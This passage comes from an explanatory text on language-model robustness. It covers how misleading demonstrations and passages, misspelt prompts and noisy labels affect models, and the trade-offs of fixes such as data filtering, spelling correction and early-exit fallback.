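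On some tasks, certain thresholds kept nearly all the benefit of correct demonstrations while limiting the harm from wrong ones. Other tasks required a trade-off between the two. When a model answered questions from supplied passages, it used the zero-shot fallback for only 3.0% of the questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. In the fallback cases with misleading passages, the zero-shot answer was better than the early one 71% of the time.

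### Can one repair make another problem worse?

Some repairs involve trade-offs. Li and colleagues found that leaving out 4chan posts made a model harder to steer away from toxicity. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, training on inaccurate scores made the smallest model worse on clean prompts.

Filtering might also make models less tolerant of misspelt prompts. Kojima and colleagues suggest that large models cope well with typing errors partly because their training data includes web pages with such errors. A filter that removed every carelessly typed page would remove those examples. This is a conjecture, and their results don't settle it. Their two-copy training on typing errors made models more robust, but ordinary next-token training on such text did more damage than training on clean text. Researchers could test the conjecture properly by pretraining models on the same pages with and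 without their spelling mistakes, then giving both kinds of model misspelt prompts.

Spelling correction can damage correct text. The film *Inglourious Basterds* has two deliberate misspellings in its title, and a corrector that removes them could make a question about the film harder to answer. Web standards spell the name of one common field "Referer", so code that uses the normal spelling, "Referrer", won't find it. The experiments on misspelt prompts described here didn't measure how often such errors occur. A user can reduce the risk by leaving names, quotations and code uncorrected.

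A label corrector could make a similar mistake with a user who deliberately gives "positive" an unusual meaning. It would probably restore the usual meaning and remove the rule the user wanted the model to follow. Kang and colleagues changed labels only at random, so they didn't test this case.

Early exit has the same weakness, because it limits how far the examples can move a model from its zero-shot answer. This protects the user from bad examples but gives more weight to what the model learned in pretraining. If the examples correct a popular myth in the zero-shot answer, falling back to that answer would restore the myth. The threshold test would detect this only if the test questions included such cases.
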